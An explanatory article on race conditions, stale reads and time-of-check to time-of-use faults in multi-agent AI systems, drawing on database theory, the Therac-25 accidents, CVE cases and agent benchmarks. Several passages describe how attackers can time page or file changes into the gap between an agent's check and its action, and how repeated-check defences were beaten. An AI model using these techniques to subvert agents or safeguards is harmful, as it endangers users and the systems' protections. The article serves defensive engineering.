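# Race conditions and write ordering as safety failures in AI agent systems

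## Why timing matters when agents share files, memories and permissions

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as file editors, browsers and databases. Other agents, people and ordinary programs usually change the same files, notes, logs and permission records, which together make up the system's shared state. A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the uncontrolled timing or order of operations that run at the same time. Engineers have studied such faults in operating systems and databases for decades. They also occur in agent systems, but over longer periods, because a model may reason for a minute between reading a fact and acting on it, and the fact can change in that time.

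Agents already share data on a large scale. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but they all claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in one database. Anthropic's engineers chose that kind of database partly because it can handle simultaneous writes from 1,000 agents. Smaller systems have the same structure. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends a common store, with no central coordinator, for work in which agents build on one another's findings. It also warns that agents working side by side on one codebase may edit the same file or make incompatible changes without knowing it.

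### The agent loop and its snapshots

An agent's scaffold, the software around the model, runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls before the model writes a message for the user.

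The scaffold adds new text to the end of the prompt without changing what came before. In Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one so that OpenAI's servers can reuse computation from the previous query. If the agent opens a file at its third step, the prompt therefore still contains that version at its fortieth, even if the file on disk has since changed. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the result of a read an "immutable perception". The agent goes on treating the value it read as current until it reads again or the scaffold notifies it of the change.

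Codex does pass on some changes. If the user alters the agent's permission settings in the middle of a conversation, the scaffold detects the change and appends a message with the new rules. But it isn't notified when a colleague edits a spreadsheet or an administrator changes an access list on another server. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, but this doesn't update any outdated values that carry over.

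### The basic faults and guarantees

In a simple race condition, two clerks both sell the last seat on a flight because each checked the seating plan before the other had entered a sale. A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault, listed as *CWE-367* in MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses, occurs when a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the outdated result. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a browser agent looks at the front page of a news site and picks a spot to click. While the model is reasoning, an advertisement loads over that spot, and the click lands on the advertisement. The timing window is the interval between the check and the action that relies on it.

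An atomic operation happens as a single step, with no chance for anything else to happen partway through. A bank transfer should be atomic, so that no one who looks at the two accounts ever finds that the money has left one and not reached the other. Jiang and colleagues trace the browser fault to the lack of any such operation on the web. No standard mechanism lets an outside program freeze a page while the program selects an action, so an agent cannot check the page and click on it in one atomic step.

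A stale read means relying on a value that has since changed, like going to a shop based on last year's opening hours. A lost update is a change that a later writer silently overwrites because they started from a version without it. If you email a spreadsheet to two colleagues and save both replies under the same name, you will probably cause one. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a case with two agents. One speeds up a function in a file while the other fixes a bug elsewhere in it. Both started from the same copy, so whichever saves last erases the other's work, and neither sees a conflict.

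Write ordering is the order in which writes take effect and become visible to readers. If someone uploads a photo album and then sets it to private, both writes succeed, but anyone who visits between them can see all the photos. Serializability guarantees that running tasks concurrently gives the same result as running them one after another in some order. For example, two cashiers who share a till can serve customers at the same time, as long as the money and stock end up as they would have if the customers had been served one at a time in some order.

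These faults often occur together. An outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025, which involved conventional software, not AI agents, combined several of them. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, several copies of a program kept the internet address records of a large database service up to date. Before applying a set of records, each copy checked once that its set was newer than the one in force. One copy ran unusually slowly, and by the time it reached the main address, another copy had already installed newer records there. The slow copy's check was now out of date, and it overwrote the newer records with its old ones. A clean-up step then deleted the old set, which removed every address for the service in the affected region.

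### A worked example

Suppose a company runs two agents, A and B. Only A is allowed to read a restricted document about planned redundancies. They share a notes page, and a background program marks sensitive notes as restricted shortly after they appear.

| Time | Event | A's access to the document | Who can read the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Agent A opens the document, and the text enters its context | allowed | no summary yet |
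| 10:00:20 | An administrator withdraws A's access | withdrawn | no summary yet |
| 10:00:45 | A finishes reasoning and writes a summary to the shared notes | withdrawn | everyone on the team |
| 10:01:10 | Agent B reads the notes | withdrawn | everyone on the team |
| 10:01:30 | The background program marks the note as restricted | withdrawn | cleared readers only |

Two separate things went wrong. At 10:00:45, agent A relied on an outdated permission to use a document it had lost the right to read 25 seconds earlier. The summary was also visible to the whole team for 45 seconds, and B read it during that time. Fixing one problem would not fix the other. If the administrator had never changed A's access, B would still have read about the redundancies. If the notes page had created the note and its restriction in one atomic step, B could not have read the note, but A would still have used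 the document after losing access.

Serializability would have prevented B from seeing the text, but not necessarily A from using an outdated permission. If A's job (including marking its note as restricted), the administrator's change and B's visit run one after another in any order, B finds either no note or a restricted one. Leaving aside B's visit, though, the actual run ends exactly as it would have if A had finished its whole job before the administrator acted: a restricted note exists and A has no access. A serializable system can therefore still let an agent use a document after the agent has lost the right to it. To prevent that, the system needs a further rule about the moment of the write, such as checking A's permission again immediately before the summary takes effect.

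### What slow reasoning does to the odds

Nothing in the example depends on language models as such. A conventional program could have opened the document, summarised it and posted the result in the wrong order. It would have done so in a fraction of a second, though, and the administrator's change would have had to fall inside that fraction. Yang and colleagues contrast the milliseconds that a tool call takes with the seconds or minutes that a model spends reasoning. Lyu and colleagues make the same comparison between database transactions and agent runs. (Measured window lengths for particular products come later.)

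A simple model gives a sense of what the difference is worth. Suppose that relevant changes arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate *r*. Cut a window of length *w* into *n* short slices. The chance that one slice contains no change is about 1 − *rw*/*n*, so the chance that all of them are free of changes is about (1 − *rw*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−*rw*) as the slices get thinner. The chance of at least one change in the window is therefore

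P = 1 − exp(−*rw*).

If one relevant change occurs every ten minutes, P is about 0.0008%, or one in 120,000, for a window of 5 milliseconds. It rises to 9.5% for a window of 60 seconds and 39% for five minutes. The rate is illustrative, and a quiet archive or a busy code repository would have a very different one. The ratio between the risks depends less on the rate, because P is almost proportional to the length of the window while *rw* is small. Going from 5 milliseconds to a minute multiplies the risk by more than 11,000, so a fault that a tester of conventional software might never see can affect an agent within a few hours.

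Agents also tend to read a great deal, which raises the chance that something they read will change before they act. Lyu and colleagues note that agents search entire code repositories and list every item in a system before acting. If a plan depends on 20 items and each changes on average once every ten minutes, the combined rate is two changes per minute, and the chance that at least one item changes within 60 seconds is 1 − exp(−2), or 86%. But many changes do no harm, so *r* should count only those that would have altered the action. For example, a new line that another agent adds to the end of a log file seldom affects anyone's plan.

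Independence is the weaker assumption, because changes on real systems come in bunches. People revoke permissions in batches when a project ends, and agents that start together on one job edit the same files in the same hour. Copies of one model also behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents came online at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. Bunching can make a collision less likely in a window chosen at random, since the same number of changes leaves longer quiet stretches, but agents on a joint task are busiest when the others are. An attacker who controls a web page can also time a change to fall inside the window, in which case the formula gives no useful estimate.

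### When every step reports success

Some races only waste money, as when two agents do the same job twice. A race becomes a safety failure when what goes out of date is a protection, such as a withdrawn permission or a restriction on who may read a note, or when the race leaves something dangerous in place that everyone believes has been repaired. This can happen without any agent misbehaving. Lyu and colleagues measured one such case on a live cluster, a group of servers under common management. Agent A had to repair services that were running a faulty software image. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services, which would later take a small share of real traffic. A listed the services at the start, before the trial copy existed. B read the faulty image name at 4.5 seconds and built the copy from it at 6.1 seconds. A repaired the originals at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported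 success, although the copy still used the faulty image. A's final check had found the copy, but A judged it to be outside the incident it had been asked to fix.

If the two agents had run one after the other, in either order, the copy would have been left on the good image. The fault came from the way their steps interleaved, which neither agent's log records on its own. A reviewer who read only one log would find competent work, and both agents would pass an evaluation that tested them one at a time. The faulty copy also raised no alarm, because it carried no traffic yet. Much AI safety work looks for models that have bad goals or have been misled by malicious instructions, and this case involves neither.

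Races of this type killed people long before language models existed. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays, and X-ray mode needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstruct two overdoses at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the command line. The screen displayed "beam ready", and she started the treatment. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software checked for edits only during the first part of that time. If an operator finished a correction within the eight seconds, the screen showed it, but the routine that set the beam still used the original entry. Another routine,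 running at the same time, used the corrected entry to position the equipment in the beam's path, and the software never checked that the two matched.

The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations estimated that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, while the display showed an underdose. He died five months later. In April the same operator made the same quick correction for a second patient, who died within three weeks. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist explained how fast they had to type. Leveson and Turner considered the particular coding error less important than the decision to rely on software alone to keep patients safe. The older Therac-20 contained the same error, but it had independent circuits that kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the only symptom was that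 fuses blew repeatedly whenever a new class of students began to practise on the machine.

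## Kinds of concurrency failure and what each one endangers

Engineers in several fields have classified timing faults like the Therac-25's, and most of their categories apply to agents with little change. Some faults spoil a piece of work, while others let people read what they shouldn't or let an agent act without permission.

### Classifications from conventional software

Lu, Park and colleagues (2008), in *Learning from Mistakes*, examined 105 concurrency bugs from real programs. Apart from deadlocks, most were atomicity violations or order violations. In an atomicity violation, another operation runs between steps that the programmer meant to be indivisible, as in a lost update, where another writer changes the data between an agent's read and its write. In an order violation, two steps happen in the reverse of the order the programmer relied on. For example, a summary might be posted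 before the restriction that should cover it. A deadlock occurs when two parties each hold something the other needs. One agent might reserve the test server and wait for a file that another agent has reserved while waiting for the server.

Atomicity and order violations are both defined by what the programmer intended. In an agent system, that intention may be written only in a prompt, or not written down at all, so a checking tool has little to compare the run against.

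Database researchers avoid this difficulty by listing the bad outcomes directly. Berenson and colleagues (1995) and Adya (1999) described anomalies that can occur when transactions overlap, and defined each isolation level by the anomalies it rules out. In a dirty read, a transaction reads a change that its writer hasn't yet made final, such as a half-finished draft that the writer then abandons. In a non-repeatable read, a transaction reads the same item twice and gets different values. A phantom is a new item that would have matched an earlier search. The trial copy that kept its faulty image in Lyu and colleagues' cluster was a phantom, because it did not exist when the repairing agent made its list.

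Write skew is harder to spot. Suppose at least one of two backup servers must stay on. Two agents each see both servers running, and each shuts down a different one. Neither overwrites the other's change, and each action is fine given what the agent saw, but now no backup is running. A rule that only checks whether the item being written has changed would allow both shutdowns.

Message delivery between computers can also go wrong. Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues' *TaxDC* (2016) classified 104 concurrency bugs in data-centre software, taken from Cassandra, HBase, Hadoop MapReduce and ZooKeeper (*[Paper review] TaxDC* (2016)). According to *Paper Review* (2021), most of these bugs arose because a message arrived at a bad moment, a machine failed or restarted at a bad moment, or both. Agents that send each other plans and corrections are exposed to the same problem.

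Security specialists classify the weakness in the code. In MITRE's catalogue, CWE-362 covers race conditions in general and CWE-367 covers the TOCTOU kind. GCVE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, a page in a public vulnerability database, links 1,408 reported vulnerabilities to CWE-367. Two of the 2026 entries concern software that AI developers use:

- The login library better-auth issued single-use codes, but looked up each code and deleted it in two separate steps. Two simultaneous requests could both redeem one code, and each received its own working set of access tokens. AI agents that connect to tools through the library were among the affected clients.
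- Diffusers, a library for loading image-generation models, blocks code that comes with a model unless the user has explicitly allowed it. It made that check on one download and then loaded the model from another, about half a second later. If the model's owner changed the files in between, unapproved code could run.

The maintainers have fixed both. The 1,408 entries can't show how often races happen by accident, because people file security reports about exploitable weaknesses and seldom about an agent overwriting a colleague's paragraph.

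### The agent versions

Yang and colleagues describe four hazards in systems where several agents work at once. In their example of a stale read, one agent reads a configuration file and writes a program that connects to the addresses listed there, while another agent updates those addresses. Their lost update is the earlier case of two agents editing one file. In a stale correction, agent A broadcasts a plan and agent B sends a correction, but agent C starts on the original plan before the correction reaches it. Action-message desynchronization affects agents that both talk and change a shared world, as in experiments set in Minecraft. An agent acts on a message about the world that was sensible when written, but a third agent has since changed the world.

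A stale correction is a stale read of a message, and Yang and colleagues classify it that way. A separate name is still useful because the correction may be a safety instruction. If an administrator tells a group of agents to leave a database alone, the instruction may not take effect until minutes after they send it.

These descriptions are informal, and for some time the field had nothing more exact. Yu, Ni and colleagues wrote in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (March 2026) that nobody had formally defined consistency for memory shared between agents. They split the problem into two questions: when and in what order one agent's writes become visible to others, and how an agent should reconcile conflicting or outdated records when it reads them.

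Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, supplied formal definitions three months later. Khan models an agent's operation in three phases. The agent reads some items and the list of available tools, then generates its output, and finally commits its writes. Suppose operation *i* reads an item at time *r*ᵢ and commits at time *w*ᵢ, and another agent's operation *j* writes to the same item at time *w*ⱼ. Stale-generation occurs when

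*r*ᵢ < *w*ⱼ < *w*ᵢ

and the value that *j* wrote differs from the value that *i* read. In Khan's illustration, a booking agent reads a travel date of 14 June and starts drafting a reservation. The user moves the trip to 21 June while the model is still generating, and the agent books the 14th.

A phantom-tool anomaly occurs when an agent picks a tool that is available at *r*ᵢ but gone by *w*ᵢ. Khan defines two more anomalies similarly. In a causal-cascade, an operation remains in effect after the system cancels another operation it relied on. In tool-effect reordering, the surrounding software carries out an agent's actions in a different order than the agent issued them. A fifth anomaly, split-view, occurs when two agents read different values of the same item at the same moment, which requires several copies of the shared memory.

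Khan arranges the four main anomalies into levels of guarantees. Level L0 rules out nothing, L1 rules out stale-generation, L2 adds causal-cascade, L3 adds tool-effect reordering and L4 adds phantom-tool. The order reflects practicality rather than severity, and Khan calls all 24 possible orders equally valid. Phantom-tool comes last because keeping the list of tools stable for a whole operation is the most demanding requirement, so a system can reach L3 and still let an agent call a tool that an administrator has just removed.

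A model checker produced a small example of each of the four anomalies, and Khan used Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, to show that a concrete design can meet every level. The proofs comprise 274 separately verified statements. Practical testing was more limited at the higher levels. Live agents ran on the L1 designs. For L2, Khan replayed real agent sessions through the verified software, which prevented the cascade in all 120 sessions where a supervising agent had withdrawn a plan. L3 and L4 have run only on scripted schedules.

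One of Khan's results is that, to rule out stale-generation, a system must ensure that what an agent read still holds when the agent commits. Guaranteeing that the information is correct when the agent reads it is not enough, since the booking agent's date was correct at that moment.

That makes L1 stricter than serializability in one respect. In the redundancy example, agent A posted its summary after losing access to the document. If A's permission record counts as one of the items it read, this is stale-generation, which L1 forbids but a serializable system might allow. When agent B visited the notes page, it read the current version of a note that nobody had restricted yet, which breaks no rule at any level up to L4.

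### What each failure endangers

Neither Yang and colleagues' list nor Khan's includes a failure of confidentiality. Both come from a tradition of judging correctness by the final state, where a secret that someone read for 45 seconds may leave no trace. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. They address part of this gap by treating permissions, credentials and deletion requests as state that can go out of date like any other. A stored credential can grant access long after its owner meant it to lapse, and a deleted record can survive in a summary made from it. Ding and colleagues found that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving such state than on governing, repairing or giving it up.

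The table sorts the failures by the property they endanger. Confidentiality means that only permitted readers see something, and authority means that an agent acts only with permission still in force. Integrity of work means that nobody's contribution disappears or rests on facts that have changed. Accuracy of records means that logs, messages and status pages match what happened.

| Kind of failure | Agent example | Property lost | Attacker needed? |
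|---|---|---|---|
| Stale read, or stale-generation | An agent books the old travel date after the user has changed it | Integrity of work; authority if the outdated item is a permission | No |
| Lost update | Two agents save different edits to one file, and only the later one survives | Integrity of work | No |
| Write skew | Two agents each switch off a different backup server | Integrity of work | No |
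| Stale correction | An agent carries out a plan before a correction reaches it | Integrity of work; authority if the correction was a prohibition | No |
| Action-message desynchronization | An agent relies on a message about supplies that another agent has since used up | Accuracy of records | No |
| Causal-cascade | An agent keeps building on a plan that its supervisor has withdrawn | Integrity of work | No |
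| Tool-effect reordering | A customer receives confirmation of a refund before the refund goes through, and it then fails | Accuracy of records | No |
| Phantom-tool | An agent calls a tool that an administrator removed while the model was reasoning | Authority, if anything still honours the call | No |
| Exposure before protection | A sensitive note is readable until a background program restricts it | Confidentiality | No, though an attacker can watch for the gap |
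| TOCTOU on untrusted content | Files pass a safety check, and their owner then replaces them | Authority | Yes, for deliberate substitution |
| Double use of a single-use approval | Two simultaneous requests redeem one login code | Authority | Not for the fault, but usually for the harm |
| Deadlock | Two agents wait for each other indefinitely | None of the four; work stops | No |

Most of the failures in the table need no attacker, so a defence that only looks for malicious input will miss them. The same fault can also fall under different columns depending on the data it affects. An outdated travel date costs the price of a ticket, but the same sequence of reads and writes on a permission record means that an agent has used access it no longer had.

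### How common they are

Yang and colleagues argue that timing failures are already a substantial share of what goes wrong in multi-agent systems. Part of their evidence comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). For that paper, Cemri, Pan and colleagues had people read transcripts of agent teams and built a taxonomy of failures called MAST. Yang and colleagues put one MAST category, inter-agent misalignment, at 36.9% of failures and trace it to "stale reads, inconsistent state".

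The taxonomy doesn't support that reading. In the current version of the study, which covers 1,642 runs, the category accounts for about 32%, and none of the definitions of its six subcategories mentions timing. Three of them describe failures of reasoning or communication that can happen even if nothing changes while the agent is thinking: the agent doesn't ask for clarification when it should, drifts away from the task, or does something other than what its own reasoning called for.

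The other three could result from a race. In one, an agent ignores another agent's input, and a stale correction would probably look the same in a transcript. In another, an agent fails to pass on information, perhaps because the information came too late to be useful. In the third, a conversation unexpectedly restarts, possibly because the scaffold lost some state. But the labels don't separate these causes from ordinary inattention, and transcripts often don't show which version of a file or message an agent saw. *ToMAS* (2026) interprets the same category as a failure to track what other agents know and intend, and builds a test of that ability. That interpretation fits the definitions better than Yang and colleagues' does.

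Yang and colleagues also cite stronger figures from Silo-Bench, a benchmark of multi-agent coordination, where premature submission made up 37.2% of failures and failure to reach consensus 29.9%. Premature submission is an order violation almost by definition. Failure to reach consensus is more ambiguous, since agents can disagree for reasons unrelated to timing.

Khan looked for stale-generation in the public MAST data. The release contains 1,242 runs in several log formats, and Khan's software could convert 600 of them (48%) into sequences of reads and writes. Khan found no stale-generation in those 600, which gives an upper bound of 0.61% at 95% confidence for runs like them. However, stale-generation requires one agent to read a shared item that another may later change, and only a small fraction of the 600 runs had that structure. Most of the agents in the data talked to each other instead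 of editing common files. The result is evidence against blaming MAST's failures on races, but it doesn't show how often races occur in teams that do share files.

In one of Khan's experiments, GPT-4o agents worked through six scenarios modelled on the example projects that come with popular agent frameworks, 100 times each. Stale-generation never appeared in the five scenarios that had no shared workspace. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor read and wrote a common workspace, and it appeared in 90 sessions. Khan also examined 16 standard ways of arranging a team of agents and found six that allowed the fault. When their agents ran concurrently, those six produced it in all 20 trials with each of three model families. The other ten never did, so how the agents shared data mattered far more than which model they used.

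A rate of 90% overstates the harm, because a value can change without affecting the decision. Khan measured the effect on decisions by taking cases in which an agent had read an item before a colleague filled it in, then rerunning the agent with the filled-in value. A reviewer assessing a shared document reached a different verdict in all 43 cases, an engineer resolving support tickets changed course in 18 of 33, and an editor writing a definition from scratch changed course in none of 100. Another language model judged whether the free-text answers differed in substance, and a person who checked 60 of these cases without seeing its judgements agreed with it on 59. In the workload that paired the editor with the reviewer, about 30% of the detected faults affected a decision, always the reviewer's. This sensitivity in the reviewer is a safety concern because agents that check other agents'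 work are often there as a safeguard.

### Whether they form a separate class

There's a good case that these are ordinary software bugs. Khan, who has done the most to formalise them, calls the anomalies structural analogues of known ones and claims no new theory of concurrency. The fault in better-auth was conventional, and so was the repair, which made the library claim and delete a login code in one atomic step. Even the long pause between reading and writing has precedents, since people editing a wiki page may think for half an hour before they save. Wiki software has long been able to warn them if someone else has changed the page.

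Khan replies that agents combine features that the classical theories assume are absent. Models of computer memory assume that operations finish within a bounded time and that the set of items each one reads is fixed in advance. Database theory assumes that the system protects whatever a transaction has read until the transaction ends. An agent may generate for minutes while nothing protects the items it has read, and it decides what to read as it goes. Its set of tools can also change in the middle of an operation, which has no equivalent in relational databases. A database can undo a failed transaction, but it can't recall an email the agent has sent or, in many cases, a payment it has made.

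The argument from reasoning time is the weaker part of this reply because it concerns a difference of degree. Longer reasoning time affects how likely conflicts are and how burdensome each remedy is, and Yang and colleagues use it to explain why neither existing tools nor better models will be enough by themselves. The unpredictability of what agents read is a more serious difference. A database can handle unexpected queries because every read passes through it and can be recorded. An agent also reads web pages, command output and messages from colleagues, and usually no single system records all of these reads.

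Even with a complete list, nobody can reliably trace which inputs a model's decision depended on, the way a programmer can for a line of conventional code. A cautious system would have to assume the decision depended on everything in the prompt. For a plan that depends on 20 items, as in the earlier calculation, it would reject most one-minute operations, including many sound ones like those of Khan's editor. A system could instead guess which items matter, but it would sometimes guess wrong.

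The established names for concurrency faults fit agent systems well enough, but the established remedies require knowing what an operation depends on. Counts of agent failures also rarely include timing as a possible cause. Yang and colleagues point out that a system with a 70% success rate could be failing 20% of the time from stale reads alone, and current benchmarks would count those failures together with reasoning mistakes.

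## When a page, file or account changes between an agent's check and its action

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault can occur with only one agent, if its environment changes while it reasons. Security researchers described such faults in the 1970s, and the version they know best involves files.

### The file race and its two remedies

On the Unix operating system, some programs run with full administrative rights on behalf of ordinary users. Before such a program writes to a file, it has to check that the user's own permissions allow it. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes the usual method, in which the program checks whether the user may write to the file with a given name and then opens the file with that name. If the name comes to refer to a different file between the two steps, the program opens a file whose permissions it never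 checked. Several versions of the terminal program xterm had this flaw, which could give an ordinary user write access to the system's password file.

The flaw arises because Unix looks up a path name afresh each time a program uses it, so anyone who can alter a folder along the path can change which file the name leads to. A file descriptor, which a program receives when it opens a file, stays bound to that file, and no other process can redirect it. Bishop and Dilger conclude that the flaw is exploitable only if the program leaves a gap between checking a name and using it, and someone untrusted can change what the name refers to during that gap.

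One remedy is for the program to open the file once, then check it and use it through the descriptor, which stays bound to the same file. Bishop and Dilger tested a prototype tool for finding these flaws on sendmail, a widely used mail program. The tool reported 24 suspicious intervals, and they judged five to be real. One could expose other users' confidential files. The next version of sendmail fixed it on systems that let a program change a file's permissions through a descriptor. Bishop and Dilger also showed that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it contains an exploitable flaw of this type, so any search tool will sometimes miss flaws or raise false alarms.

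The other remedy is to combine the check and the use in one atomic step, such as a command that opens a file only if the user's own rights allow it. In *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Dean and Hu (2004) proved that extra checks can't replace an atomic step if a program can check permissions only by name, no single command both checks a file and returns a fixed handle on it, and an attacker can win every race. The attacker can then put the permitted file in place for every check and the forbidden one for every other step. Every check passes, and because the other steps all find the same file, no inconsistency reveals the swap. The proof applies to anything that a program can't check and acquire in one step.

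Dean and Hu then dropped the assumption that the attacker wins every race. Their defence repeated the check and the opening *k* more times, so that an attacker had to win 2*k* + 1 races. If each win is an independent event with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with probability

*p*^(2*k* + 1).

With seven extra rounds and *p* = 0.1 for each race, an attacker's chance of success is one in 10¹⁵. A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a reply also titled *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, beat the seven-round version in 92 of 100 trials on one operating system, 98 on another and 100 on a third. They had found a way to make each race easy to win, so the small probabilities no longer applied. Several defences for agents also shorten the time between check and action without eliminating it, and the case for them similarly assumes that an attacker is unlikely to win the race.

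### Gaps between tool calls

Research on the agent version of this fault is recent and sparse. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey from July, sorted 39 papers on the security of the software and systems around agents, only two of which dealt mainly with TOCTOU faults. That count is somewhat low, since the survey omits an April 2026 study of desktop agents, and at least two more studies have appeared since the survey. Rashidi traces TOCTOU faults to a design in which authorization is "checked once and trusted forever", a defect that also affects permissions and approvals.

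In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) started from AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. They removed the tasks designed to test malicious instructions and those needing fewer than two tool calls, which left 66 of the original 97. AgentDojo supplies a reference sequence of tool calls that solves each task. Lilienthal and Hong read these sequences and labelled a task as exposed if an early call read something and a later call relied on it staying the same. For example, an agent might read a bill in one call and pay it in the next. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks as exposed.

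They then tested three defences, using GPT-4o as the agent's main model:

- **Rewritten prompts.** A language model rephrased each request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. The number of exposed plans fell only from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong think the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of tools. An agent that has to pay a bill must read it first, however the user words the request.
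- **A monitor.** GPT-4o read the descriptions of the tools and marked pairs that could form a risky check and use. The monitor was meant to stop an agent that was about to complete such a pair. It detected 25% of the exposed cases in the reference sequences and 14% in the sequences that the agent planned for itself. The monitor knew only the tool descriptions, while the human labellers also considered the request and the plan.
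- **Fused tools.** A single tool replaced each marked pair and ran both calls without returning to the model in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed call sequences (trajectories) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

In 56 of the 66 tasks (85%), the reference solution includes a check and a later action that a change in between could undermine. The 12% describes what the agent did when it ran. An agent may take another route or stop early, so an exposed task needn't produce an exposed run. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because 55 of the agent's own plans for these tasks were also exposed, and Lilienthal and Hong give no separate rule for labelling executed runs. If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the improvement from 12% to 8% is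 about three tasks. Both the 85% and the 12% count cases where a change would matter, whether or not anything changed, so neither measures harm.

Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused tools as atomic, but 0.07 seconds still pass between the two calls, and another program can write to the data in that time. If, as before, one relevant change arrives every ten minutes on average, fusing the tools cuts the chance of an accidental change in the gap from about 1 in 350 to 1 in 8,600. An attacker could still aim for the gap. To make the pair atomic, the service that holds the data would have to carry out both steps as one transaction. The fuser also relies on the monitor to find the risky pairs, and the monitor misses most of them. Nor can the fuser help when the model has to interpret the first result before it can choose the next call.

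Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared a short gap between check and write with no gap. They ran 16 kinds of administrative action, such as deleting a file or granting a role, on a PostgreSQL database. One version of the software reread each record just before writing to it, as a separate step. When up to 16 other programs made changes at random times, at most 0.2% of this version's attempts led to an unsafe write. When the experimenters made a change during the gap every time, 45.5% did, the same rate as with no check. A single database command that tested the conditions and wrote the result together allowed no unsafe writes in either experiment.

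### Pages that change before the click

Jiang and colleagues studied a narrower gap, between an agent's view of a web page and its next action on that page. Let *s*꜀ be the state of the page when the agent observes it, and *s*ᵤ its state when the action arrives. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent is vulnerable when

*s*꜀ ≠ *s*ᵤ and Bind(*a*, *s*꜀) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*ᵤ).

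A page can therefore change a great deal without harm, as long as the action still refers to the same thing. The race is the same as the one with files, except that a button or a price changes between the check and the action.

DynWeb, a benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, covers three kinds of change. A layout change moves, adds or covers elements on the page. A data change alters a value the agent relied on, such as a price, without changing the layout. Expiring state means that a step that was valid when the agent looked is no longer valid when it acts. They built nine test pages, added five real sites and ran ten popular open-source agents on them.

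| Kind of change | Built test pages | Real sites | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers a link; a carousel rotates; a late advertisement displaces an item | eBay and Amazon home pages | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket price rises; a share price drops; an item sells out; an auction bid rises | Yahoo Finance, CoinMarketCap, a shared Google Sheet | 10 of 10 |
| Expiring state | A one-time login code expires; a CAPTCHA times out | None | 10 of 10 |

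Every agent either passed all the cases of a given kind or failed them all. The three that handled layout changes identify a button or link by a reference to the element itself, while the other seven click at screen coordinates. A click at a coordinate goes to whatever is there at that moment, just as a path name opens whatever file is there when it is used. An element reference is more like a file descriptor, because the action follows the element if it moves and usually fails if it disappears, instead of landing on something else. How an agent reads the page seems to matter less. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks by coordinates, and it failed the layout cases.

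Binding an element reference early helps an agent act on the right element, but the agent must separately check that the facts behind its decision still hold. In one test, the user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but by the time it presses the correct button, the price is $700. An agent can also type an expired login code into the correct box. If it requests a new code and takes just as long again, it may never log in.

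Some of the real-site tests are strict. For example, an agent that has to report Apple's share price fails if the price changes before it answers, and the price changes every few seconds during market hours. An agent that reasons for ten seconds is likely to fail, and a person reading the price aloud might too. Jiang and colleagues chose not to score the harm from failures, so their results show that the fault is general but not that every instance is serious.

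### Checking again just before the action

Jiang and colleagues call their defence pre-execution validation. While the model reasons, standard browser functions record changes to the page's structure, text and element sizes. Immediately before the action, the software checks this record. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

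A test of the defence used OpenAI's sample browser agent, which had failed all 14 cases, and ran each case ten times. Without validation, every case produced a failure. A warning about page updates in the agent's prompt made no difference, because the agent still chose its action from the old view. With validation, no case produced a failure. Validation added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with 5 to 15 seconds of reasoning.

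A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the action. Jiang and colleagues ran two stress tests of 1,000 trials each, with page changes aimed at that gap, and the agent failed in two trials of one test and three of the other. They consider such attacks impractical because an attacker can't tell when the model will finish reasoning. Dean and Hu also relied on unpredictable timing when they added random delays to hide when their checks ran, but Borisov and colleagues defeated that defense. The stress tests therefore measure only two attack strategies, and a better one might succeed more often. To close the gap, Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers accept an action together with a precondition and carry it out only if the precondition still holds. This would apply the second remedy for the file race to web pages.

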